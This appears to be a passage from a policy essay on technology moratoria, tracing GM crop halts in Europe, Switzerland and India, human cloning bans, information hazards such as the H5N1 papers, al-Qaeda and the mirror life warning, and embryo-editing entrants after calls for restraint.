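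The moratorium was only one reason for this decline. Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) reports that the number of trials kept falling in most member states after the EU revised its rules, and that fear of vandalism discouraged planting. Consumers were also hostile, which would have lowered expected sales under any law. Some kinds of trial, such as those of plants with altered nutrients, were declining in the United States too.

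European research on genetically modified crops did not recover as American stem cell research did. Allmark (2025), in a student thesis, describes a steep decline in European trials since the 1990s and the relocation of private research to countries with looser rules, while American trials held steady. Lheureux and Menrad had warned in 2004 that small companies would be slow to return and that young scientists might leave for the United States. A lost market is harder to replace than a lost grant, which a donor can cover.

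### Where farmers planted the crops

The contrast in planted area is much larger. In 2002 farmers worldwide grew GM crops on 58.7 million hectares. Spain, the main grower in the EU, had 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize, or 0.04 per cent of the total. A researcher named Charlie, in a forum post about protests against technologies, gives more recent figures of about 0.1 million hectares in Europe and over 70 million in the United States.

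Europe's halt did not prevent the crops from spreading elsewhere, but it may have slowed their spread, because a country that exports food to Europe has a reason to avoid crops that Europeans reject. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. However, the United States was arguing its side of a dispute, and those governments may have had their own concerns.

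In 2015 the EU allowed its member states to ban the cultivation of GM crops it had approved, and more than half did. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the GM rules also applied to plants edited this way.

On 17 June 2026 the EU moved to loosen its rules on some gene-edited plants. *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (European Parliament, 2026) announces a law that divides these plants into two categories. Plants with only a few changes, which could also have come from conventional breeding, will be exempt from most of the GM rules, while those with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. The law will apply two years after it enters into force.

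Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide cannot enter the lighter category, as Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains. Those two traits made up more than half of the traits in European field trials up to 2001. The EU has therefore opened its market to a new generation of crops while keeping strict rules for most crops of the kind it stopped approving in the 1990s. Opponents say even this goes too far, and in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) they accuse the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

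### Switzerland: five years that became twenty-five

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in November 2005, against the advice of their government and parliament. Its supporters wanted to gain time to learn more about the risks and to protect GM-free farming. The moratorium has since been extended and is now due to end in December 2030. *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (Isliker, Fischer and Hettich, 2026) and *Legal bases and requirements* (Swiss Federal Office for the Environment) trace how the reasons for it changed.

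| New end date | Main reason or occasion |
|---|---|
| 2010 (original vote) | Study the risks; protect GM-free farming |
| 2013 | Wait for a national research programme; prepare rules for growing GM and other crops side by side |
| 2017 | Parliament renewed the moratorium while debating farm policy |
| 2021 | Public scepticism; protection of GM-free production and consumer choice |
| 2025 | Examine gene editing and see what the EU would do |
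| 2030 | Give Parliament time to pass a law on gene-edited plants |

Switzerland's national research programme reported in 2012 that GM plants carried no greater risk than conventionally bred ones. The moratorium was supposed to allow time for such findings, but Parliament extended it four more times. In 2025 the lower house voted 153 to 42 for the latest extension, and the upper house passed it with no votes against, Swissinfo reported. The original bill would have ended the moratorium in 2027, but the government asked for a longer extension.

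Extending the moratorium was easier for politicians than letting it expire, which would have required them to accept GM crops or write permanent rules for them. Each extension also gave farmers and food companies more time to build businesses that relied on the absence of GM crops. Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering* describes a debate in which one member of parliament said that marketing Swiss food as GM-free was working, while another complained of "a complete innovation blockade". Isliker and colleagues suspect that the government's reasons for the moratorium have become partly economic, which would make it harder to justify under the Swiss constitution.

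Field trials and the sale of authorised GM food remain legal in Switzerland. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, from the government's biosafety committee (SECB), lists one GM soya and three GM maize strains as authorised. But an application for a field trial takes about six months to prepare and another six to decide. Isliker and colleagues conclude that this burden, together with the lack of any prospect of sales, has made applied research less attractive. Their conclusion fits the European experience, although it is about incentives rather than a measured decline in research.

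In April 2025 the Swiss government proposed a law that would exempt gene-edited plants without foreign genes from the moratorium. A new kind of plant would still need a risk assessment, and consumers would have to be able to recognise the products. Testbiotech's *Switzerland in favour of more precaution and freedom of choice* (2025) praises the draft as a possible model for the EU. *Following the adoption of EU rules on new breeding methods* (2026), from the industry association scienceindustries, says that Switzerland now has the most restrictive rules in Europe and that the draft would do little to change this.

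Opponents of GM crops have sought another popular vote to impose tighter limits. They submitted their signatures in February 2026, but apparently too few were valid. In June they announced a criminal complaint, alleging that at least 5,000 signatures had gone missing during the official count, as Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026) reports.

### India: a hold without a date

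India's moratorium on Bt brinjal, an aubergine with a bacterial gene that protects it from insects, never had an end date. In October 2009 the country's GM regulator approved commercial growing of what would have been India's first GM food crop. After public consultations in seven cities, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, overruled the regulator on 9 February 2010, as the Centre for Science and Environment's *Moratorium on Bt brinjal* records.

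Ramesh's decision, printed in Outlook India's *'A Moratorium On The Release Of Bt-Brinjal...'*, allowed the hold on Bt brinjal to end once independent studies had established the crop's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". The hold counts as a moratorium because it has a condition for ending, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet that condition. No study can satisfy a whole public, and the decision set no test for when the public was satisfied. By 2025 India had exempted the simpler kinds of gene-edited plant from its GM rules and announced two gene-edited rice varieties, but the hold on Bt brinjal remained.

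Enforcement was weak. Soon after the decision, a minister told the Parliament of India that the environment ministry had received no reports of illegal planting. In 2019 GM brinjal turned up on a rented farm in the northern state of Haryana, and the farmer had to destroy his crop in front of officials and activists (Vasudeva, 2019, *The mysterious case of GM brinjal cultivation*). According to Deccan Herald's *Illegal cultivation of Bt brinjal suspected in Haryana*, an agent had delivered the saplings to him at a bus stop, and he did not know where the seed came from.

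The government called this a one-off, and it may have been. But a campaigner for organic farming, not a government inspector, reported the crop to the regulator. Mongabay-India's *No country for regulation of genetically engineered crops* (2019) describes an earlier request for state governments to act against illegal GM crops that led to no action on the ground. With so little inspection, the absence of other reports is very weak evidence of how many farmers were growing it.

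The seed may have come from Bangladesh, which approved four varieties of Bt brinjal in October 2013, but nobody has established this. Seeds are small and farmers can multiply them, so a neighbour's approval weakens a ban on a crop in a way it would not weaken a ban on a drug that needs a factory.

### What the crop halts cost

Critics say that Europe's caution has left the crops it does allow in the hands of a few large companies. Many opponents of GM crops would not welcome this result, because they also dislike the power of large seed companies. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, put the cost of taking a GM crop through the EU's approval process at several tens of millions of euros, which few small companies can afford. Even before the process reached its present form, small and medium-sized companies accounted for only 6 per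 cent of European field trial notifications.

Differences in law between neighbouring countries also create practical problems. Plant breeder Bruno Studer argues in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that Switzerland will face more paperwork and find it harder to exchange plants for research and breeding if it departs from the new EU law.

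Defenders reply that countries are entitled to decide what they grow and eat, and that contamination could destroy the commercial value of GM-free food. The Swiss government has also said repeatedly that neither farmers nor consumers need GM crops. If so, the moratorium does little harm, but it also prevents very little. However, farmers have no way to show demand for GM seed while they cannot legally buy it.

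The illegal market in Haryana shows some of that demand. An opinion piece in Spontaneous Order reports that two farmers each bought 1,200 GM saplings at seven times the normal price, and calls this proof that India needs the crop. The purchases show that some buyers expected a large benefit, but two purchases are weak evidence that they were right, and scarcity may have driven up the price. In The Wire's *The Bangladesh Bt Brinjal Story Is Not So Rosy*, supporters of the moratorium reply that many of the first 20 Bangladeshi farmers to receive the legal seed reported losses, though 20 farmers in their first season are also weak evidence.

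None of these figures measures how much harvest farmers lost, or how much extra pesticide they used, because of the moratoria. Estimating that would require assuming which crops companies would otherwise have developed for European and Indian farms, since those projects never started.

### Human cloning after Dolly

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Dozens of countries prohibit reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person.

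In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an udder cell. The announcement led to bans on human cloning. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. California passed a five-year ban the same year and made it permanent in 2002. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in January 1998. Britain quickly passed a ban in 2001 after a court decided that its existing law did not cover cloned embryos.

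The US Congress never passed a ban on human cloning, although the House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003. Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, but members disagreed about whether to prohibit cloning embryos for research as well. An attempt to negotiate a United Nations treaty failed over the same disagreement. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, calling on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain, which allowed research on cloned embryos, voted against it.

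A few people announced they would clone a baby regardless. Richard Seed, a physicist from Chicago, said in early 1998 that he would open a cloning clinic, but he never produced a clone. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, claimed in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It promised independent DNA tests, but the journalist arranging them soon withdrew, saying he had no access to the family and the story might be a hoax. Panayiotis Zavos, a former partner of Antinori's, later said he had transferred cloned embryos to several women, none of whom had a baby.

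An inexpensive DNA test could have settled any claim that a human clone had been born, and a genuine clone would have made its creators famous. The claimants' failure to provide such a test is strong evidence that they had not produced a clone.

### Did the bans stop it?

For the first 15 years or so, biology was probably a bigger obstacle to human cloning than the law. The Roslin team started with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb, and human eggs proved even harder to work with. South Korea allowed research on cloned human embryos, and its government generously supported Hwang Woo-suk, who fraudulently claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have obtained stem cells from them. An American team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov succeeded in 2013. Scientists with money, legal permission and plenty of eggs had failed for years at an earlier and easier step than producing a healthy baby, so a ban on producing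 one cannot have prevented many births in that time.

The bans may have mattered more since then. In January 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to 21 females and obtained two healthy infants. Both infants they obtained from adult cells soon died. A doctor who tried this on people could expect to put dozens of women through failed pregnancies, and perhaps to see babies die. Many doctors would refuse even if cloning were legal. But safety is also a main reason for the laws, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the bans from the effect of the risks.

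Demand for human cloning is also weak. Most infertile couples can use IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves. Scientists who wanted cloned embryos as a source of matched stem cells gained an alternative in 2007, when researchers learned to turn human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells.

Cloning a dog is legal in the United States, and some owners pay a company there about $50,000 to do it. The comparison with human cloning is imperfect, because these customers accept failed pregnancies in animals that nobody would accept in women. If human cloning were legal and as reliable as dog cloning, a few bereaved parents would probably pay for it too. The bans and the professional disgrace attached to human cloning may therefore be preventing a small trade now, but there is little evidence that the trade would otherwise be large.

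### Why these halts lasted

The crop and cloning halts have lasted much longer than the scientists' pauses of 1974 and 2012, even though more people had money at stake. One reason is that breaking them in secret is difficult or brings little benefit. A company cannot secretly sell seed to thousands of farmers, and a laboratory can identify a conventional GM plant from its foreign DNA. A doctor could clone a child in secret, but would not gain fame or customers by doing so.

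Gene editing has weakened this advantage. As Studer explains, no test can tell whether a small mutation came from CRISPR, from nature or from the radiation and chemicals that breeders have legally used for more than 75 years. If inspectors cannot recognise a banned plant, the ban depends on breeders' honesty. The EU's new law reflects this difficulty, since its more lightly regulated category covers plants that could also have arisen without gene editing.

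Licensing also helped. Because a company needs permission before it sells a GM crop, the ministers who opposed GM crops in 1999 could simply withhold approval instead of passing and enforcing a ban. Switzerland's moratorium took more effort because it would have expired unless Parliament renewed it, but public opinion made renewal the safe choice for politicians.

Public support probably contributed to the European halt from the start. Charlie estimates that protests raised the chance of the EU moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, though this is a rough guess based on a few hours of research. Public hostility certainly continued after the moratorium ended and kept GM food off the shelves.

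Weak demand may have mattered most. Demand from American couples who wanted children sustained IVF for decades without federal money, and no comparable group has pressed for cloning. European farmers had some interest in GM crops, but their customers did not want to eat them. Indian cotton farmers did not have this problem because cotton fibre is not eaten. In the early 2000s they illegally planted insect-resistant cotton on a large scale in Gujarat, before the regulator had approved any, and the government eventually legalised the technology.

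## Publicity: whether warnings advertise what they warn against

A call to halt a technology draws attention to it. People who had never heard of the work may learn that it is possible, which removes the risk of pursuing something impossible. They may learn that it is powerful, since experts rarely warn about weak technologies. They may also learn that others are holding back, which leaves room for newcomers, such as the start-ups that entered embryo editing after scientists had called for a halt.

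The same publicity can put people off. Scientists may avoid a subject that their colleagues have come to fear, and funders may withdraw. Other researchers may start work on defences, which doesn't slow the technology but can make it less dangerous. In the formula for relative pace, stigma increases s (the share of work covered), because it can discourage research that nobody was asked to stop.

A warning can also slow a technology and still make it more dangerous. Suppose ten laboratories are working towards a hazardous organism out of curiosity. After a warning, nine of them stop, but a military programme gets the idea and starts work on a weapon. Activity falls from ten groups to two, a relative pace of 0.2, but one of the two now intends harm. The warning may still have been worthwhile if the military programme cannot succeed without the results that the nine laboratories would have published.

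### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *We summarized the top info hazard articles* distinguishes ideas from the details needed to carry them out, and malicious people from careless ones. Public warnings rarely contain such details, so their main hazard is the idea itself and the attention it receives. The post also lists the opposite risk, that people who hear about a danger will dismiss it.

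*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the risk of publicising an idea depends on who is likely to misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and highly capable, they probably know the easy ideas already, and publishing those ideas mostly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an easy idea can be risky, because many of them would never have thought of it.

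Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. This also kept most other laboratories from working on an antitoxin. Some of them later received samples, and their results contradicted the original claims about how unusual the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. An Australian team did publish a worrying result in 2001 about mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and some experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on smallpox drugs. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that calling "Info hazard!" shuts down discussion, since nobody can give the reasons for it without spreading the information.

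Lewis and colleagues also describe a ban that drew attention to a weapon. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments renounced the use of chemical and biological weapons. Japan concluded that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and started its own programme. Historians usually trace this reasoning to Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led the programme. But Ishii wanted money for a new kind of weapon and had good reason to tell his superiors that rival powers took it seriously, so he may have used the protocol mainly to justify a programme he already wanted.

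### The dispute over the bird flu papers

Attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Fouchier described his H5N1 results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted them to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* (Cañada, 2013), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers in October. In December it announced that the journals should publish them without the methods and that only authorised researchers should see the full versions.

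This plan soon ran into trouble. American law allowed the government either to classify the research or to leave the journals free to publish it, with no option in between. Other countries might have left an international programme for sharing information about pandemic flu if the United States held the results back. Participants at the World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 also favoured full publication, partly because it was so hard to decide who should have access. In March the board read revised drafts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers were out by 22 June, about three months later than planned.

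Lewis and colleagues argue that secrecy imposed at such a late stage can backfire, because a public row over whether to release information publicises it, shows malicious people which approaches experts fear most, and rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations. The row over H5N1 very probably made the two studies better known than the papers alone would have, since a government board asking journals to censor a virus study gets press coverage that most papers about flu in ferrets don't.

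But the people most able to use the methods were virologists, who read *Nature* and *Science* anyway. Much of the extra attention must have come from people who could not have repeated the experiments. Fouchier's talk had started the controversy before the board made its request, so the board did not cause all the attention. Nobody can know how much coverage the papers would have received if the board had approved them in October, and there is no public record of anyone trying to misuse them.

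The effects on lawful research are much better documented. Publicity made the two teams famous, but it also made their kind of research harder to do. The dispute led to a year-long pause and stricter American funding rules, and it probably made the government more willing to stop funding similar experiments in 2014.

### A letter on a computer in Kabul

The best evidence that warnings can attract a malicious group comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal (2004), someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand text documents.

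One of the documents was a letter from Zawahiri to the group's military commander, Mohammed Atef, dated 15 April 1999. Bergen's *The Osama bin Laden I Know* prints an excerpt about chemical and biological weapons, in which Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly voicing concern that such weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could get.

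Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious propaganda motive for crediting the West with the idea. Lewis and colleagues accept his explanation and write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. Still, the letter is one man's account of his group's thinking, and it can't be literally true, because a Japanese cult had killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which made news worldwide. Zawahiri presumably meant that the warnings had made him consider such weapons for al-Qaeda.

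Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition instead. Years before the September 2001 attacks, al-Qaeda's leaders regarded getting weapons of mass destruction as an obligation, and bin Laden called it a religious duty. The group also had ties with Pakistani nuclear scientists. This explanation is compatible with the letter, because a group that already wanted such weapons may have turned to biological ones sooner after Westerners kept describing them as cheap and easy.

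Biological weapons were not easy for al-Qaeda to make. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* quotes Cullison's finding that the programme had a proposed start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri began by reading foreign medical journals, and some of the material was decades old. Later assessments disagreed about how far the group got. OODA Loop's *Al Qaeda Near Biological, Chemical Arms Production* summarises a report that drew on captured documents and interrogations and found the programme considerably more advanced than American analysts had known. In 2008 one European counter-terrorism official told the Los Angeles Times, in *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD*, that if al-Qaeda did not already have biological weapons, it was close. John Parachini of RAND, an American research organisation, thought the group lacked the necessary facilities and experts.

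The letter is good evidence that warnings drew al-Qaeda's interest and perhaps some modest spending, but not that they led to a usable weapon. Al-Qaeda has never carried out a known biological attack. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he already knew about anthrax without any warning. Exaggerated warnings may even have led al-Qaeda to waste time on something it could not do, though nobody who issued them could have counted on that.

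### The mirror life warning

The scientists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 had considered whether doing so would advertise it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but known life overwhelmingly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. The scientists fear that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise it, leaving it free to infect people, animals and plants.

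*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) recounts an earlier warning from 1992, when chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. The danger got little attention, but scientists still set out to build mirror cells, driven by curiosity and the hope of new medicines. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist among them, met in Virginia to suggest daring projects to the National Science Foundation, and they settled on mirror bacteria. The foundation made two awards that year, worth nearly $4 million together, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Chinese and European funders also supported research in the field.

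Around the same time, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to study the risks of mirror organisms with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the other specialists he consulted. The group grew, and in 2024 its members briefed the White House, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore before publishing anything. Then 38 scientists in nine countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not pose extraordinary dangers.

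The accompanying *Technical report on mirror bacteria* acknowledges that its release "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development". It gives two reasons for publishing anyway. The first is that well-meaning scientists were likely to create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. The second is that a malicious group would struggle to create them within a decade unless others unwittingly did the hard parts, because the work would take many skilled people, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. Publication would make that help less likely while giving the group little it could use soon. James Smith, a co-author who now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports work on the risk, told 80,000 Hours that he found the first reason the most compelling.

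This reasoning fits mirror life better than it fits most biological weapons, because the people closest to making the organism were open to persuasion and those who might want to misuse it were far from being able to. But the idea will remain public as the work gets easier, and the scientists cannot control how others describe the difficulty. Most experts put mirror life 10 to 30 years away. Yet Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that the geneticist George Church, who signed the warning, said somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. Zawahiri's letter suggests that claims that a weapon is easy to make are more likely to attract a malicious reader than claims that it is terrible.

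### Who stopped, and who objected

Some of the scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells now oppose doing so. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay. Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared in the 2019 funding. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, writes that research groups have scaled back or abandoned earlier projects. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported that no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism.

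Publicity deserves only part of the credit, because colleagues had privately persuaded several leading researchers before the *Science* article appeared. Relying on private conversations might have kept the idea from spreading, but the organisers could approach only the scientists they knew about, and funders could hardly have announced that they were refusing such projects without explaining why.

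Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have since decided not to pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The organisations probably gave up little by taking these positions, since hardly anyone was asking for money to build a mirror organism by then. The positions may matter more in ten years, if the work becomes cheaper and a new generation of scientists finds it exciting.

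There was still no general moratorium in early 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed because he considered a halt to direct attempts to create mirror life an uncontroversial first step. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) described the possible harm as catastrophic and the foreseeable benefits as few, but did not call for a ban. That March, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for international "red lines". *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reported that governments had still not set out any policy response by the end of July, and found that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the subject.

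Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, argues that mirror organisms are far beyond the reach of present science and fears that a broad moratorium would stop research with medical value. In *Nature*, he compared a halt now to banning alternating current before electrification, as summarised in *Mirror Life* (Turner, 2025). In practice, he and Adamala disagree over whether to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Zhu thinks it would greatly speed up drug discovery, while Adamala would stop short of it because she thinks the remaining path to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward once one existed.

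Others doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, considers the evidence that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system weak, and expects several common antibiotics to work against them. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin ranks the threat to humanity at "about position 382 on my list". He was also unconvinced by an alarm raised so far in advance, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. If these critics are right, the warning advertised a poor weapon and its main harm will be stigma. Turner cites an essay by Alexander Titus, who argues that alarms about recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops led to similar calls for halts, and that the benefits arrived without the disasters. But precautions may have helped to prevent some disasters, and Zhu's drugs do not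 require anyone to build a living mirror cell. Neither side has given figures showing whether research on mirror molecules has slowed since 2024.

Another worry is that warnings will lead governments to compete. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers say that someone might go ahead despite the warning because they reject the scientific case, believe the risks are controllable, or expect to use mirror life as a weapon. A warning is most likely to create the last motive, because it describes how destructive the organism could be. Kalra and colleagues nevertheless regard secrecy as "infeasible and destabilizing", since the materials and skills exist in many countries. They want the United States to avoid statements that could provoke a rivalry, and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that another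 country is trying.

The warning has also led to defensive research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants to study, without making mirror bacteria, how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* in November 2026 that detecting mirror life might now be possible. The grants are among the clearest effects of the publicity, because few funders would pay for defences against an organism that nobody had described as dangerous.

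### What would show that interest rose or fell

*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, published in CNRS Le journal by France's national research agency, notes that the field of mirror life is in its infancy but already much discussed. Such discussion is easy to document, but showing that interest in building mirror organisms had changed would require data on how many scientists had applied for funding to do it, how many had received any, and who had ordered the specialised materials. A sustained rise in such orders from unfamiliar customers would be more worrying than extensive press coverage.

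The baseline is so low that small changes would be hard to interpret. A field that received two American awards in 2019 could easily go several years without another, whether or not anyone had issued a warning. The worldwide baseline is also uncertain, because the Congressional Research Service could not verify how much the European Union and China had spent.

Research on mirror molecules is a larger field, and a difference-in-differences study could compare it with research on other artificial molecules that the body breaks down slowly. If mirror-molecule research fell relative to the comparison field after 2024, that would suggest stigma had spread to work the scientists had not asked anyone to stop. The study would have to sort papers by purpose, because defensive research also mentions mirror life and could make a shrinking field appear to grow. It would also have to start before December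 2024, since some leading researchers had already heard the case against mirror life in private by then.

None of this would detect secret work, so the visible evidence is biased. A scientist who gives up mirror life can say so publicly and earn respect for it, but someone who pursues it as a weapon will keep quiet. Memorable stories create the opposite bias, because people repeat the one about al-Qaeda and have no stories about the groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing. Claims that warnings about AI inspired people to found AI companies raise a similar problem.

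New support for halted work is easy to trace when it is public, as California's support for stem cell research was. Evidence about people who intend harm tends to surface late and by chance. Zawahiri's letter, for example, became public because a reporter in Kabul needed to replace his computer and bought one that al-Qaeda had used.

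## New entrants: whether prohibitions draw in those willing to ignore them

A halt may improve the odds for anyone who ignores it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first to make a discovery gains $100 million and that trying costs $12 million. A newcomer facing nine equally good rivals has a one-in-ten chance, worth $10 million, and stays out. If eight of those rivals agree to a moratorium, the newcomer's chance rises to one in two, worth $50 million, and joining looks attractive. But only someone willing to defy the moratorium would join, so the halt causes eight careful competitors to leave and a less careful one to enter.

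A halt can also favour the least cautious even if no new groups enter the field. If 100 groups could do an experiment, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of respecting a call to stop, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Any group that does is probably one that worries little about the risks.

Sceptics of this argument reply that a halt also makes the discovery less valuable and raises the cost of attempting it. If journals refuse to publish the discovery and nobody can legally sell it, it may be worth only $30 million. If experienced scientists and ordinary suppliers keep away, trying may cost $24 million. An even chance of $30 million is worth $15 million, which is less than the cost of trying, so the newcomer stays out. Many would-be entrants also lack the skill to succeed however much they spend, as the people who promised cloned babies apparently did.

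Heritable genome editing is the best available test because scientists called for restraint before anyone had announced an attempt, and several people and companies later set out to do it anyway.

### The first edited children

In March 2015 two groups of scientists published warnings about human gene editing. Forty years after Asilomar, Paul Berg, David Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Science* that they strongly discouraged any attempt to produce edited babies but supported laboratory research. A separate group, writing in *Nature*, wanted scientists to stop editing human embryos even in the laboratory. Some scientists had already edited embryos by then. In April MIT Technology Review reported that a Chinese team had done so and found the method too unreliable for making people.

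That December, national science academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. In a statement with no legal force, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. They encouraged laboratory research to continue.

In February 2017 a committee of the American academies went further and concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight and only where there was no reasonable alternative. MIT Technology Review ran the headline "U.S. Panel Endorses Designer Babies to Avoid Serious Disease".

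He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples soon afterwards. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was later born from another pregnancy. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* describes these three as the only known children edited as embryos.

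By several accounts, He Jiankui took the 2017 report as conditional permission and cited it to justify his plans. But his experiment did not meet the report's conditions, because the fathers had HIV and fertility clinics could already keep them from passing it on by washing their sperm.

He Jiankui also wanted to be first. His team told an ethics committee that it hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive field and to surpass the invention of IVF. This fits the idea that a large prize attracts reckless people. However, a halt is supposed to attract entrants by reducing competition, and he apparently thought competition was growing. The expert statement that encouraged him was also the more permissive one, so his case is better evidence that loosely worded conditions can embolden someone than that a prohibition can.

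He Jiankui gained little from editing embryos. Leading journals rejected his paper, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Alexander and Swetlitz (2025), in *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push*, report that he was also banned for life from working in reproductive technology. His imprisonment showed other scientists what they might be risking, but it did not deter him permanently. In June 2025 he announced plans for a new embryo-editing laboratory in Austin, Texas.

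In March 2019 Berg signed another appeal with the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They asked governments to allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted others and had broad support at home.

Three months later Denis Rebrikov, who ran a genome-editing laboratory at Russia's largest fertility clinic, said he planned to implant edited embryos. Rebrikov is the closest match to the entrant the argument predicts, because he had the skills and access to patients, and he had seen the outrage over He's experiment. But he said he would ask for official approval, and Russia's health ministry called such work premature. Rebrikov has not announced a pregnancy.

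### Four companies, two closures

In May 2025, three societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks fully would take "much more than a decade", according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. By the end of that year, reporters had linked three American start-ups to plans to edit embryos.

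The oldest, Bootstrap Bio in California, began around the end of 2023. Its founders originally wanted to edit adults' genes to make them more intelligent, then decided that editing embryos would be faster. Alexander and Swetlitz found that the company had at one point planned human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. It stopped work in late 2025. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED that it had promising laboratory results but ran out of money.

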